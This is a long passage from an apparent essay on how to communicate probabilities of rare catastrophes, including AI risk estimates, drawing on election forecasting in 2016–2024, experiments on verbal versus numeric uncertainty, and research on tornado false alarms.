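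METR's reviews of another risk, that AI models will automate research and development, show a similar gap between the rating and the case for it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its rating of "very low". In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Neither "low" nor a percentage can show readers how good the evidence is or how close the next step up might be, so both need a separate statement about the evidence.

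There is a reasonable case for using words here, because "0.3%" could look like a measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. But a company that chooses between "low" and "very low" is already estimating a probability, and using a word makes the estimate vaguer without making it better founded. Cotra also complains that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly verify or refute. Printing a range of percentages beside every rating, as Budescu's group tested, would be an easy first step.

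### Ranges and admitted uncertainty

Geoffrey Hinton gives a range of 10% to 20% and adds that any such number is a wild guess. Forecasters who admit this much uncertainty seem to lose little of the public's trust when they express it in numbers.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), including one on the BBC News website. People read figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement that the figure was uncertain. A numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, if at all, while a statement in words that the number might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

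In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons reported 11 studies with 4,806 people, who received advice before predicting uncertain events such as sports results. Advisers who said they weren't sure got worse ratings than confident ones. But advisers weren't rated worse for giving a probability or a range of outcomes, and people who had to choose between two advisers tended to prefer the one who gave uncertain advice. On this evidence, Hinton's range probably harms trust in him less than his remark about guessing does, although the remark is honest and he should keep it.

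Neither group studied a range of probabilities for a single event, which is harder to interpret. The unemployment rate has a true value that may lie inside the range, and a basketball score will eventually fall inside or outside it. Nobody can check a range for the chance of an AI catastrophe in either way. A forecaster who gives a range of 1% to 10% might mean that experts disagree, that the answer depends on an assumption, or that new evidence could easily change the estimate. The forecaster should say which.

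The essay *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* recommends giving a precise figure and saying separately how easily it could change. Rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest 10% makes them measurably less accurate, and it turns a 4% risk into zero. Extra digits matter most near zero, because a 2% risk is twice as large as a 1% risk, while the difference between 86% and 87% is trivial for most purposes.

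Statements about how an estimate may change have to fit the present estimate. Gelman and colleagues describe this as the martingale property, which means that a consistent forecaster expects tomorrow's probability to equal today's on average. Suppose a researcher now says 4% and thinks that next year's experiments will move the estimate to either 1% or 13%. The researcher must then consider the move to 1% three times as likely as the move to 13%, because ¾ × 1% + ¼ × 13% = 4%. Stating the two possible values and their odds tells readers more than giving a range of 1% to 13%.

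Low percentages can also make a forecaster seem unsure. In experiments from 2016, Rajesh Bagchi and Elise Chandon Ince found that people thought a forecaster who gave a team a 70% chance of winning was more confident and more accurate than one who gave it 30%. Yet a 30% chance of winning is a 70% chance of losing. Similarly, a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 4% may sound hesitant next to one who puts it at 90%, despite being 96% confident that it won't happen.

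### When "50%" means "I don't know"

When members of the public give a probability of "50%", they often don't mean a one-in-two chance. Surveys that let people name any percentage tend to get a surplus of answers at exactly 50. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin concluded in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that many of these people were thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty" and meant that they had no idea.

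In the Senate survey by Westwood and colleagues, 17% of people answered 50% for both the candidate's vote share and the chance of winning. Some of them may have said 50% because they didn't know. But the forecast vote share was always within five points of 50%, so their answers about vote share were close to correct.

A few such answers can badly distort the average for a rare event. Suppose 80 people out of 100 give an AI catastrophe a 2% chance, and the other 20 write 50% because they have no idea. The average is 11.6%, almost six times what the first 80 estimated, while the median stays at 2%. Survey designers can reduce the problem by offering a "don't know" option and publishing the full distribution of answers.

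An interviewer who hears a p(doom) of 50% can check it by asking for the probabilities of specific outcomes. The respondent might give 50% to extinction, 50% to a permanent loss of control that humanity survives, and 50% to neither. Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, not 150%.

### A small chance of a very large harm

Words are least useful for describing a risk when the possible harm is enormous. The median AI expert put the chance of a global catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 with slow progress and 10% by 2100 with rapid progress. Both count as "very unlikely" on the climate panel's scale. If the catastrophe kills 800 million people, the first estimate amounts to 640,000 expected deaths and the second to 80 million.

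Expected deaths make it easier to compare a rare catastrophe with more ordinary risks, but they are a poor headline figure. "640,000 expected deaths" sounds like a prediction of the result, much as an expected vote share does. The forecast allows for either no such catastrophe or one that kills more than a thousand times as many people.

Percentages distinguish small risks, but 0.08% and 0.8% look alike at a glance. Frequencies with a common denominator, such as 8 in 10,000 and 80 in 10,000, make the difference easier to see. Gelman and colleagues suggest that frequencies may also help readers notice improbable outcomes they would otherwise round down to zero. They admit that "if this election were held 100 times" isn't a natural way to think about a single election, and the same problem applies to AI risk.

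Charts can show these frequencies directly. In several of the experiments that Gelman and colleagues review, people estimated probabilities more accurately from charts made of countable dots or sample outcomes than from error bars or smooth curves. But in one study, fewer than 20% of people worked out how to read an animated chart properly, so even a good design needs an explanation. Small risks also need a large chart. A grid of 100 squares can't show a 0.08% chance, which is one square in 1,250.

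A wide range can also mislead readers about the overall probability. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% has an overall probability of about 5%, almost all of it from the higher figure. Readers who see only "0.1% to 10%" may settle on 1%, or on whichever end suits their argument, so the forecaster should also state the 5%.

A good version for the researcher with the 4% estimate would be "about a 4% chance, or 1 in 25, which is unlikely but much too high to ignore".

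## The 2016 election, when the unlikely outcome happened

Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 8 November 2016, although all the well-known forecasts that day made Hillary Clinton the favourite. They disagreed about how likely she was to win. FiveThirtyEight gave her a 71.4% chance, The New York Times (2016) gave her 85%, and the Huffington Post gave her 98%. Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the poll-tracking site Princeton Election Consortium, put her chance at about 99%.

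Few probabilities have had so many readers. The reaction is the fullest record of how people treat forecasters when the less likely outcome happens.

### The charge that everyone was wrong

Many commentators treated the forecasts as a single failure. On election night, CNN's Jake Tapper said that a Trump win would put the polling industry "out of business", a remark replayed in On the Media's *Nate Silver Won't Eat Crow*. Pundits proclaimed "the death of data", according to the Harvard Gazette (2017). The Washington Times (2016) wrote that Nate Silver had "confidently predicted a Clinton victory". A writer for Quanta Magazine (2016) declared that only Donald Trump had forecast the election correctly.

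Silver defended his forecast on FiveThirtyEight within days. He wrote that he had given Trump a 29% chance, while other models gave 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, and betting markets gave 18%. Trump's own campaign had put the figure at 30%. Before the vote, FiveThirtyEight had taken weeks of abuse from people who thought it was overestimating Trump's chances.

Silver attributed most of the gap between the models to their assumptions about how polling errors in different states are related. When polls overestimate a candidate in one state, they often do the same in similar states. Suppose a candidate needs to win only one of three states and has an 80% chance in each. If the polling errors are independent, she loses all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If the errors always move together, she loses all three 20% of the time, even though the polls are the same.

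In 2016 the polling errors went in the same direction across states. Clinton fell short of her polls by 4 points in Michigan, 5 in Pennsylvania and 6 in Wisconsin, and lost all three. FiveThirtyEight's model also allowed for an unusual number of voters who hadn't settled on either main candidate, about 12% in the final national polls compared with 3% in 2012. If those voters split three to two, they would shift the margin by 2.4 points in 2016 and by 0.6 points in 2012.

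Wang (2016), in *Looking ahead*, conceded the day after the vote that he had underestimated the shared error by a factor of five. "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure," he wrote. In Princeton Election Consortium's *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls (transcript)*, he traced the mistake to July, when he set up the model and the size of this error had seemed a minor detail. He had also promised to eat a bug if Trump won more than 240 electoral votes. King, in *Poll Expert Eats Bug After Being Wrong About Trump*, describes him eating crickets and honey on CNN to keep that promise.

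In an essay included in Hot Air's *Why I had to eat a bug on CNN* (2016), Wang wrote that he should have described Clinton as leading by 2.2 points, with a possible error of several points either way. His estimate of her chances depended heavily on how large he assumed that error to be. If errors are normally distributed, a 2.2-point lead gives a 99% chance of winning only when the standard deviation is about 0.95 points. With a standard deviation five times as large, the same lead gives a 68% chance, close to FiveThirtyEight's figure.

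Natalie Jackson, who built the Huffington Post's forecast, went further in a 2020 article for the Center for Politics, writing that marketing such probabilities to the general public is "at best a disservice to the audience" and could at worst affect turnout. Her model gave Clinton 84% in early October and 98% on election day, although some polls showed the race getting closer. She had left out sources of error that she considered subjective, so the model's uncertainty depended mainly on the number of days left and shrank as the vote approached. With the same lead, halving the assumed error raises the probability from 84% to 98%.

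Jackson gave two reasons for her conclusion. First, nobody can measure all the error in a poll. The published margin of error covers random sampling error, but not the error that comes from missing people pollsters can't reach or from wrongly guessing who will vote. Second, most readers lack the training to interpret the output of a complicated model.

Her first reason supports stating wider uncertainty more than it supports staying silent. A forecaster who leaves out an error because she can't measure it in effect assumes it is zero. FiveThirtyEight avoided this by looking at how far polls had missed in elections since 1972. Her second reason is harder to answer, because even a well-made win probability can lead readers to expect a landslide, as it did in the Senate survey by Westwood and colleagues. It's much less clear that this expectation keeps voters at home.

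Silver mostly blamed the media. Pazzanese (2017), in *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts*, quotes him as saying that the public hadn't been very confident in Clinton's chances but the media had. In CNN's *Nate Silver* (2017), he complained that people heard that Clinton was ahead and ignored how narrow her lead was. According to MPR News' *How did media get election wrong?* (2017), he saw the same trouble with probability in hurricane coverage and called an Associated Press tweet about Hurricane Irma "ridiculous" and "dangerous".

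This defence works for FiveThirtyEight but not for its rivals. Someone who read 98% and felt sure that Clinton would win had understood the forecast, but the forecast was too confident. *Epic Fail?*, an article in the statistics magazine *Chance*, argues that the polls never justified such near-certainty. A forecaster can fix an overconfident model by allowing for more error, but if people treat a reasonable 71.4% as a promise, the only remedies are better presentation and readers who understand probability better.

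### What Trump's win was evidence for

FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 28.6% chance of winning, and the Huffington Post gave him 2%. Both forecasts made him the underdog, so many readers considered them equally wrong. But his win was about 14 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast (28.6 / 2 = 14.3), so the result favoured that forecast. If one of the two was right, someone who had trusted them equally before the election should have been about 93% confident in FiveThirtyEight's afterwards. Someone who had favoured the Huffington Post's by 20 to 1 should still have preferred it slightly.

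A Clinton win would have been much weaker evidence, favouring the Huffington Post by 98 to 71.4, or about 1.4 to 1. A forecaster who moves from 71.4% to 98% risks a lot of credibility for a small gain.

The table compares the forecasters by the probability they gave a Trump win and by their Brier scores, where lower is better. The state scores come from *Election forecast performance* (2016).

| Forecaster | Trump's chance | Evidence from his win in favour of FiveThirtyEight | Brier score, national result | Average Brier score, states |
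|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight | 28.6% | – | 0.51 | 0.066 |
| The New York Times | 15% | 1.9 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.076 |
| Huffington Post | 2% | 14 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.090 |
| Princeton | About 1% | About 29 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.077 |

All four forecasts did worse on the national result than a 50-50 forecast, which would have scored 0.25. They did much better on the states, where assuming a repeat of the 2012 map would have scored 0.125. FiveThirtyEight did best on both measures. But the state scores aren't 50 independent tests, because a model that overestimated Clinton's chances in Michigan probably overestimated them in Wisconsin for the same reason.

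The comparison also doesn't show that 28.6% was the right number. Someone who had been certain of a Trump win would beat FiveThirtyEight by 3.5 to 1 on this one result, even if they were guessing.

Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) looked at vote margins as well as winners. FiveThirtyEight had published a range for each state, and in a comparison of 16 states, one result fell outside its range, about what 95% ranges should produce. The site also pointed out that 30% is slightly more than the chance that a baseball team trailing 3–2 wins the best-of-seven World Series. Such a team has to win two games in a row, which happens a quarter of the time if the teams are evenly matched.

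Current Affairs' *Why You Should Never, Ever Listen To Nate Silver* (2016) argued that Silver deserved no credit for giving Trump a higher chance of winning than other forecasters did. It said that Silver still thought Clinton was the clear favourite, and that it takes no statistical genius to be cautious when a race is volatile. Silver had also dismissed Trump's chances for much of the Republican primary campaign.

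FiveThirtyEight wasn't cautious about every race, though a forecaster who was would have given a similar number in 2016. In 2012, when there were few undecided voters, FiveThirtyEight gave Barack Obama a 90.9% chance, and he won. Silver also named a specific source of error that his rivals had underestimated, and Wang confirmed it. These facts are better evidence for FiveThirtyEight's method than Trump's win alone.

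### Outcome bias and the 50% line

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what anyone could have known at the time. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision as better when the patient recovered than when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. When asked, people said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

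Still, judging a forecaster by the result is sometimes reasonable. The people in Baron and Hershey's study knew everything the physician knew, including the 8%, so the death gave them no new information about the decision. Newspaper readers couldn't see the assumption about shared errors inside Wang's model, so Trump's win did give them some information about it. The bias was in treating the two forecasts alike, when readers had good reason to lose a lot of confidence in the 99% forecast and much less in the 71.4% one.

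With a small shift in the vote, Jackson's Huffington Post model would have looked better than FiveThirtyEight's, despite having the same flaw. Silver calculated that if Clinton had done 2 points better everywhere, she would have won 307 electoral votes and the polls would have picked the winner in 49 of 50 states. The Huffington Post's Brier score would then have been 0.0004 and FiveThirtyEight's 0.08.

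Many people also read any number above 50% as a prediction that the event will happen, as The Washington Times did when it treated a 71.4% chance as a confident prediction. Even Bill Scher, who explains in the Washington Monthly that a probability expresses uncertainty, writes in the same article that no such model predicted Trump's win.

A reader who uses 50% as the dividing line gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same grade. This reader also penalises well-calibrated forecasters for the losses their probabilities predict. If a forecaster gives the favourite a 70% chance in each of ten unrelated races, and those numbers are right, about three favourites should lose, and the chance that all ten win is under 3%. A perfect record of picking winners would suggest that the forecaster should have been more confident.

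Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are below 50%. Someone who reads any probability below 50% as "it won't happen" will remember a 10% estimate as a prediction that nothing would go wrong, and would think a catastrophe proved the forecaster wrong. They would think the same of a forecaster who had said 0.01%, although the catastrophe would favour the 10% estimate by 1,000 to 1.

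### Which forecasters keep their credibility

Trump's win can't show whether different wording would have protected the forecasters' credibility, because people had read many kinds of forecast before they all saw the same outcome. Experiments can vary the wording while keeping the unlikely outcome the same. Jenkins, Harris and Lark, in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, asked 291 people to read about an erupting volcano. An expert gave the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km in one of four forms: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". People rated how knowledgeable and trustworthy the expert seemed, learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km, and then rated the expert again.

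The expert lost credibility in all four groups, but lost the least with the number alone and the most with "unlikely" alone. The loss was also significantly smaller with the number alone than with "unlikely (20% likelihood)". People rated the forecast as significantly more correct when the number came before the word than when the word was used alone. A researcher who wants to publish both the number and the word should therefore probably write "a 4% chance, which is unlikely" rather than "unlikely, at 4%".

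Two further experiments used a forest fire or a flood that spread further than expected. Among 243 people, a range of 10–30% protected the expert as well as a single figure of 20% did, and both did better than "unlikely". Among 246 people, neither a narrow range (15–25%) nor a wide one (10–30%) differed significantly from the single number. So a forecaster who gives an honest range doesn't seem to fare worse after a miss than one who gives a single number.

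Whether the forecast used words or numbers affected people's opinions of the expert more than their behaviour. After the miss, people were willing to pay more for home insurance, but the form of the forecast made no overall difference to how much. It also made no detectable difference to whether they would evacuate a city near the volcano. Many of those who chose to evacuate said it was better to be safe than sorry, and evacuating had no downside in the experiment.

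In an earlier study by the same team, *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, numbers protected the expert's credibility only when the stated probability was low. When a "likely" event failed to happen, it made no difference whether the expert had used a number or a word. A general trust in numbers may therefore not explain their advantage. Another possible reason is that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so readers may feel more misled when it happens than they would after reading "20%".

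To separate these explanations, two psychologists in 2019 tested both forecasts that came true and forecasts that missed. They told 258 people about a financial adviser who said a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% or 70% chance of doing so. In the story, participants followed the advice, investing after a high forecast and not investing after a low one. Participants then learned how the stock had performed and rated the adviser's accuracy, how much blame or credit the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. A second experiment repeated the test with 601 people, using 25% and 75%.

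| Forecast | What the stock did | More credible adviser | Size of the gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low chance of a rise | Rose | The one who gave a number | 0.96, then 0.80 |
| Low chance of a rise | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" | 0.80, then 0.46 |
| High chance of a rise | Rose or fell | No clear difference | – |

People responded to the advice each phrase implied, rather than simply preferring numbers. "Unlikely" was clear advice not to buy the stock, so the adviser got more credit when that advice turned out right and more blame when it turned out wrong. "About a 20% chance" was less clear as advice because it could also draw attention to the possible gain. "Likely" and "about a 70% chance" both implied buying, which explains why they did equally well.

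The psychologists also checked whether people had marked advisers down for saying "unlikely" because they took the word to mean almost no chance. People in the second experiment translated it as 48% on average, far above the 25% it was supposed to match. The adviser's credibility depended on whether the advice had worked out. Once the psychologists accounted for that, the gap between the stated probability and the outcome had almost no connection with credibility.

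These results suggest that organisations have an incentive to describe small risks in words rather than numbers. If a company calls a 4% risk "unlikely", there is a 96% chance that the event won't happen, and the company may then look more credible than if it had said 4%. It would look less credible only if the event occurred, which is when people would most need to trust it. An invented stock tip is very different from an AI disaster, so the effect may be larger or smaller in practice. But many years without the event would be a poor reason to keep describing the risk in words.

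### Trust after several elections

Forecasters usually publish more than once, so readers can switch to another forecaster after a favourite loses. *In Dice We Trust*, by Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, tested whether they do in a 2024 study of 498 people from states where presidential elections are often close. Each person went through ten invented elections between a Democrat and a Republican, and the favourite lost two of them. Before each vote, participants saw a professional-looking forecast website. After each result, they rated their trust in the forecast and chose which website to use next time.

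The websites differed in how they presented the forecast at the top of the page. One used text, such as "Davis wins 85 in 100 outcomes". Another showed 100 dots, each standing for one possible result, and a third showed shaded ranges of electoral votes. The fourth dropped animated balls through a board of pegs, as in the television game Plinko.

| Experiment | People | Choice after the last election |
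|---|---|---|
| Text, dots or ranges | 300 | Text 44%, dots 37%, ranges 18% |
| Dots or falling balls | 119 | Dots 66%, falling balls 34% |
| Text or dots | 79 | Text 56%, dots 44% |

The differences were much smaller when people rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Average ratings for text and dots were both around 5. People seem to have clearly preferred certain sites without thinking them much more trustworthy, and some chose a site because it was easier to read. Democrats tended to prefer the dots more than others did.

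In every version, people trusted a forecast less when its favourite had lost. This is a clear example of outcome bias, because the researchers had chosen ten forecasts of similar quality. They measured how far each forecast's whole spread of possible electoral votes was from the actual result, and the forecasts whose favourite lost did about as well as the others. People also tended to trust forecasts more when their own candidate was ahead.

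Yang and her colleagues tried two remedies. One marked the actual result on the original forecast to show people that it had been among the possibilities. This had little or no effect on average and sometimes lowered people's ratings, perhaps because it reminded them of the miss.

The other remedy exaggerated the uncertainty, because people tend to treat a likely win as certain. For the dots, the researchers roughly doubled the spread of outcomes, which turns an 85% chance into about 70%. A note on the page told readers about the change. It raised trust ratings slightly at best and didn't clearly affect which site people chose.

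This second method would be a bad idea for AI risk. The same adjustment would turn a 4% chance of catastrophe into about 19%. Forecasters would publish a number nearly five times their actual estimate to correct a mistake that researchers measured with bets on much less extreme events.

The researchers acknowledge that the experiment was biased against good forecasting. People earned more when their candidate won and could lose money by voting for a loser, so they had little reason to reward a forecast for being well calibrated. In an earlier study, *Swaying the Public?*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed 1,327 people real forecasts of the 2022 elections for governor. A single chart of dots increased trust the most after the elections. But those forecasts picked the winner in 32 of 33 states, so the study provides little evidence about how to keep people's trust after a miss.

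### What changed in 2020 and 2024

FiveThirtyEight presented its 2016 forecast with text and a U.S. map. For 2020 it added a dot chart of possible outcomes, while The Economist described chances as frequencies. Yang and colleagues recommend a text summary first, followed by dots for readers who want more detail.

Forecasters also worried more openly about uncertainty. After critics said its model gave Joe Biden too high a chance of winning, The Economist's team adjusted the model's uncertainty in the summer of 2020. According to the Center for Politics article, this moved the win probabilities by only about three percentage points and left Biden at 88%. Andrew Gelman, who worked on the model, said that every forecasting method involves arbitrary choices.

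FiveThirtyEight's final 2020 forecast gave Biden an 89% chance of winning, and he won, but it overestimated his national vote lead by 3.5 points, according to the Washington Monthly. Its 2016 forecast overestimated Clinton's lead by 1.5 points (3.6 forecast, 2.1 actual), but she lost the election. The 2020 forecast was therefore less accurate on the vote margin, though people who judge a forecast only by whether the favourite won would rate it the better of the two.

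By 2024 the forecasts were close to even. On 10 September, Silver, who had left FiveThirtyEight, gave Trump a 61.3% chance against Kamala Harris, while most other forecasters put Harris's chance in the mid-50s. Scher argued in the Washington Monthly that these numbers all meant the race could go either way. He wrote that readers could learn this from an average of the polls and should give up win probabilities.

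A poll average avoids the confusion between a chance of winning and a share of the vote. But it leaves readers to work out how safe a lead is, and in 2016 experts' estimates of Clinton's chance of winning ranged from 71.4% to 99%. AI catastrophe has no equivalent of a poll average, so a forecaster who drops the probability has to replace it with words or with the evidence behind it.

Just before the 2024 vote, Silver's forecast stood at almost exactly 50-50. Trump then won all seven swing states. Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote that 2024 was "the year the election forecasters gave up" and that, whatever happened, the result "was supposed to be razor thin". They were complaining that forecasters had refused to commit themselves, whereas people in 2016 had accused forecasters of false confidence.

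This complaint is partly fair, because a 50% forecast doesn't help pick the winner and its Brier score is 0.25 whoever wins. But a forecaster who has looked at all the evidence and found the two candidates evenly matched should say 50%. Giving either of them 70% just to seem decisive would be worse. Trump's win also wasn't strong evidence against the even forecasts. The statistician Harry Crane had given Trump a two-in-three chance, and the result supports his forecast over a 50% one by only 4 to 3.

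The other part of the mistake is to confuse an even chance with a narrow result. Suppose a forecaster expects a tie, but the error in the margin has a standard deviation of 4 points. Each candidate then has a 50% chance, yet the margin will be under 1 point only about a fifth of the time. Since polling errors in different states tend to be in the same direction, one candidate can easily win nearly all the close states.

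G. Elliott Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight, had explained this on 30 October, six days before the vote. He wrote that if the polls missed by as much as they had in 2020 and in the same direction, Trump would win all seven states and 312 electoral votes, which is the number he went on to win. Harris would win all seven states and 319 electoral votes if the polls instead overestimated Trump by 4 points.

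## Weather warnings, when the event does not come

If a researcher correctly estimates a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade, there is a 90% chance that the decade will pass without one. If the correct estimate is 4%, that chance is 96%. Someone who gives a low and accurate estimate of AI risk will therefore usually have to explain why no catastrophe happened, whereas election forecasters in 2016 had to explain why an unlikely event happened.

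Many people will remember such an estimate as a false alarm, a warning that isn't followed by the event. Weather services have counted their false alarms for years. The US National Weather Service calculates a false alarm ratio, the share of its tornado warnings that no tornado followed. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a ratio of 74% over five years. If people treated every correct 10% estimate as a warning, the false alarm ratio for those estimates would be 90%.

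### When a false alarm is worth it

Warnings can be useful even with a high false alarm ratio. If protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, it pays on average whenever the chance of the event is above C / L. When the loss is large compared with the cost, it can be worth protecting against events that probably won't happen.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes an experiment based on this rule. Students played the manager of a road maintenance company. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting paid when the chance of freezing was 20% or more. Over 60 nights, a computer advised different groups to salt at different thresholds. The costs below are for someone who always followed the advice.

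| Advised salting at a chance of | Nights advised | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The cheapest policy advised salting on 45 nights, and 29 of them did not freeze. The policy with the fewest false alarms cost $15,000 more because it missed most of the freezing nights. If the penalty were $100,000, salting would be worth its cost at a 1% chance of freezing, and 99 of every 100 warnings at that level would be false alarms.

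The same rule applies to a global catastrophe. A measure that would prevent one and costs a hundredth of the harm is worth taking at any probability above 1%. Real measures might only reduce the risk, which raises the threshold, but it could still be low enough that no catastrophe follows most warnings.

### Whether false alarms cost lives

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested whether false alarms make people stop believing warnings, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. He threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled the shocks. Each false alarm made the warnings less credible, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*.

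The most worrying evidence from real disasters is in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%. Longer notice and fewer false alarms reduced casualties by about the same amount, so the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or the reverse.

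Forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They issue fewer false alarms but miss more tornadoes.

Simmons and Sutter had data on casualties but not on how people responded to warnings. Trainor and colleagues asked 804 people what they did, in telephone interviews between 2008 and 2010, each within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings in the person's county. People were less likely to act where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. For every 10-point increase in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering were about 39% lower.

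Yet few people seemed to know the false alarm ratio in their area. Asked how frequent false alarms were, on a scale from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, although most areas had a ratio above 50%. Their answers didn't predict whether they had taken action. If false alarms made people less likely to act, they apparently did so without people tracking how often they occurred. The researchers urged caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

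A larger study found no such effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in 2016 and matched them with five years of records from their counties. On average, 87–88% of the tornado warnings in a participant's county had been false alarms, close to the 90% of the time that events correctly given a 10% chance fail to happen. In about 30% of cases, every warning had been a false alarm. The share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people there said they had taken action after a tornado alert.

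Imprecision alone doesn't explain why the second study didn't detect a small effect. In its two pairs of surveys, the odds of acting were about 6% and 3% higher for every 10-point increase in the false alarm ratio. Confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values allow a fall of roughly 3% in one pair and 6% in the other, but not 18%.

The studies differ in several ways that might explain this. Trainor's team asked about a warning from the past few weeks, while Lim's asked people to recall an earlier one. Trainor's team surveyed people across the country by landline, and many of them were older, while Lim's used an online panel in one region. Neither team could assign false alarms at random, so counties with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect how people respond.

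### What people believe about false alarms

Survey results also conflict on whether a reputation for false alarms matters. In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought their warning system was inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves after a hypothetical warning. Respondents' beliefs about accuracy partly reflected the actual record where they lived.

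Lim and colleagues found no connection between the actual rate of false alarms and the rate people believed. Participants thought, on average, that 39% of warnings in their area were false alarms, less than half the true figure. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* reports a survey of 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture in Japan after a tropical storm in 2023, which found that the perceived rate of false alarms had no significant effect on whether people took protective action.

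People may disagree partly because they mean different things by a false alarm. Of the people Trainor's team interviewed, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a few of them said forecasters had lied.

The town of Carnation, Washington, had unjustified false alarms. In July 2020, a crew working on the warning system for an upstream dam accidentally set it off, and a loudspeaker told residents that the dam had failed. The siren sounded for more than 40 minutes. This was the first of eight false alarms in four years. The mayor told Nautilus that he drove to the evacuation site each time and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, but the town's senior centre said the experience had left it better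 prepared.

False alarms about tornadoes don't seem to make people angry. In Lim's surveys, people reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. About 44% said false alarms would make them more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. What people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. The comparison with AI is also limited, because a tornado warning ends within an hour or so and people can feel relieved, while a decade without an AI catastrophe has no such moment, especially if the forecaster thinks the danger is still growing.

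Together, the field studies suggest that false alarms can do harm, but they don't show that people soon stop listening. A warning that looks careless or dishonest is a greater risk to an AI forecaster than a reasonable one that doesn't come true.

### Adding the probability

In his road-salting experiment, LeClerc could vary the false alarms directly. Of the 354 students whose results he analysed, some got only advice on whether to salt, others also saw the chance of freezing, and a control group got a temperature forecast with no advice. LeClerc scored how closely people followed the advice. A score of 1.00 meant that their decisions matched it no more often than the control group's did. He also calculated the average expected cost of their decisions, which was $920 a night at best.

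| What people got | Compliance score | Expected cost per night | Trust, from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at the 20% threshold | 1.11 | $1,050 | 2.42 |
| Advice at the 30% threshold, with fewer false alarms | 1.10 | $1,033 | 2.69 |
| Advice at the 20% threshold, with the chance of freezing | 1.20 | $991 | 2.83 |

Raising the threshold to 30% made no significant difference to any of the three measures. Adding the probability improved compliance and decisions, but its effect on trust fell just short of significance. The published version, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), also reports that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. People followed the advice least at the 40% threshold, which had the fewest false alarms but missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. According to *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective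 If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2015), the researchers described false alarms as at most "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found a similar benefit in a more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The chance of the loss varied but averaged 50%. When protection cost 75 tokens, it was worth buying only if the chance was above 75%, so a sensible player with no forecast would take the risk. The researchers tested whether a forecast could persuade people to abandon that default when they should:

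- With only the advice to pay, people paid 62% of the time.
- With only the probability, they paid 88% of the time.
- With both, they paid 82% of the time.

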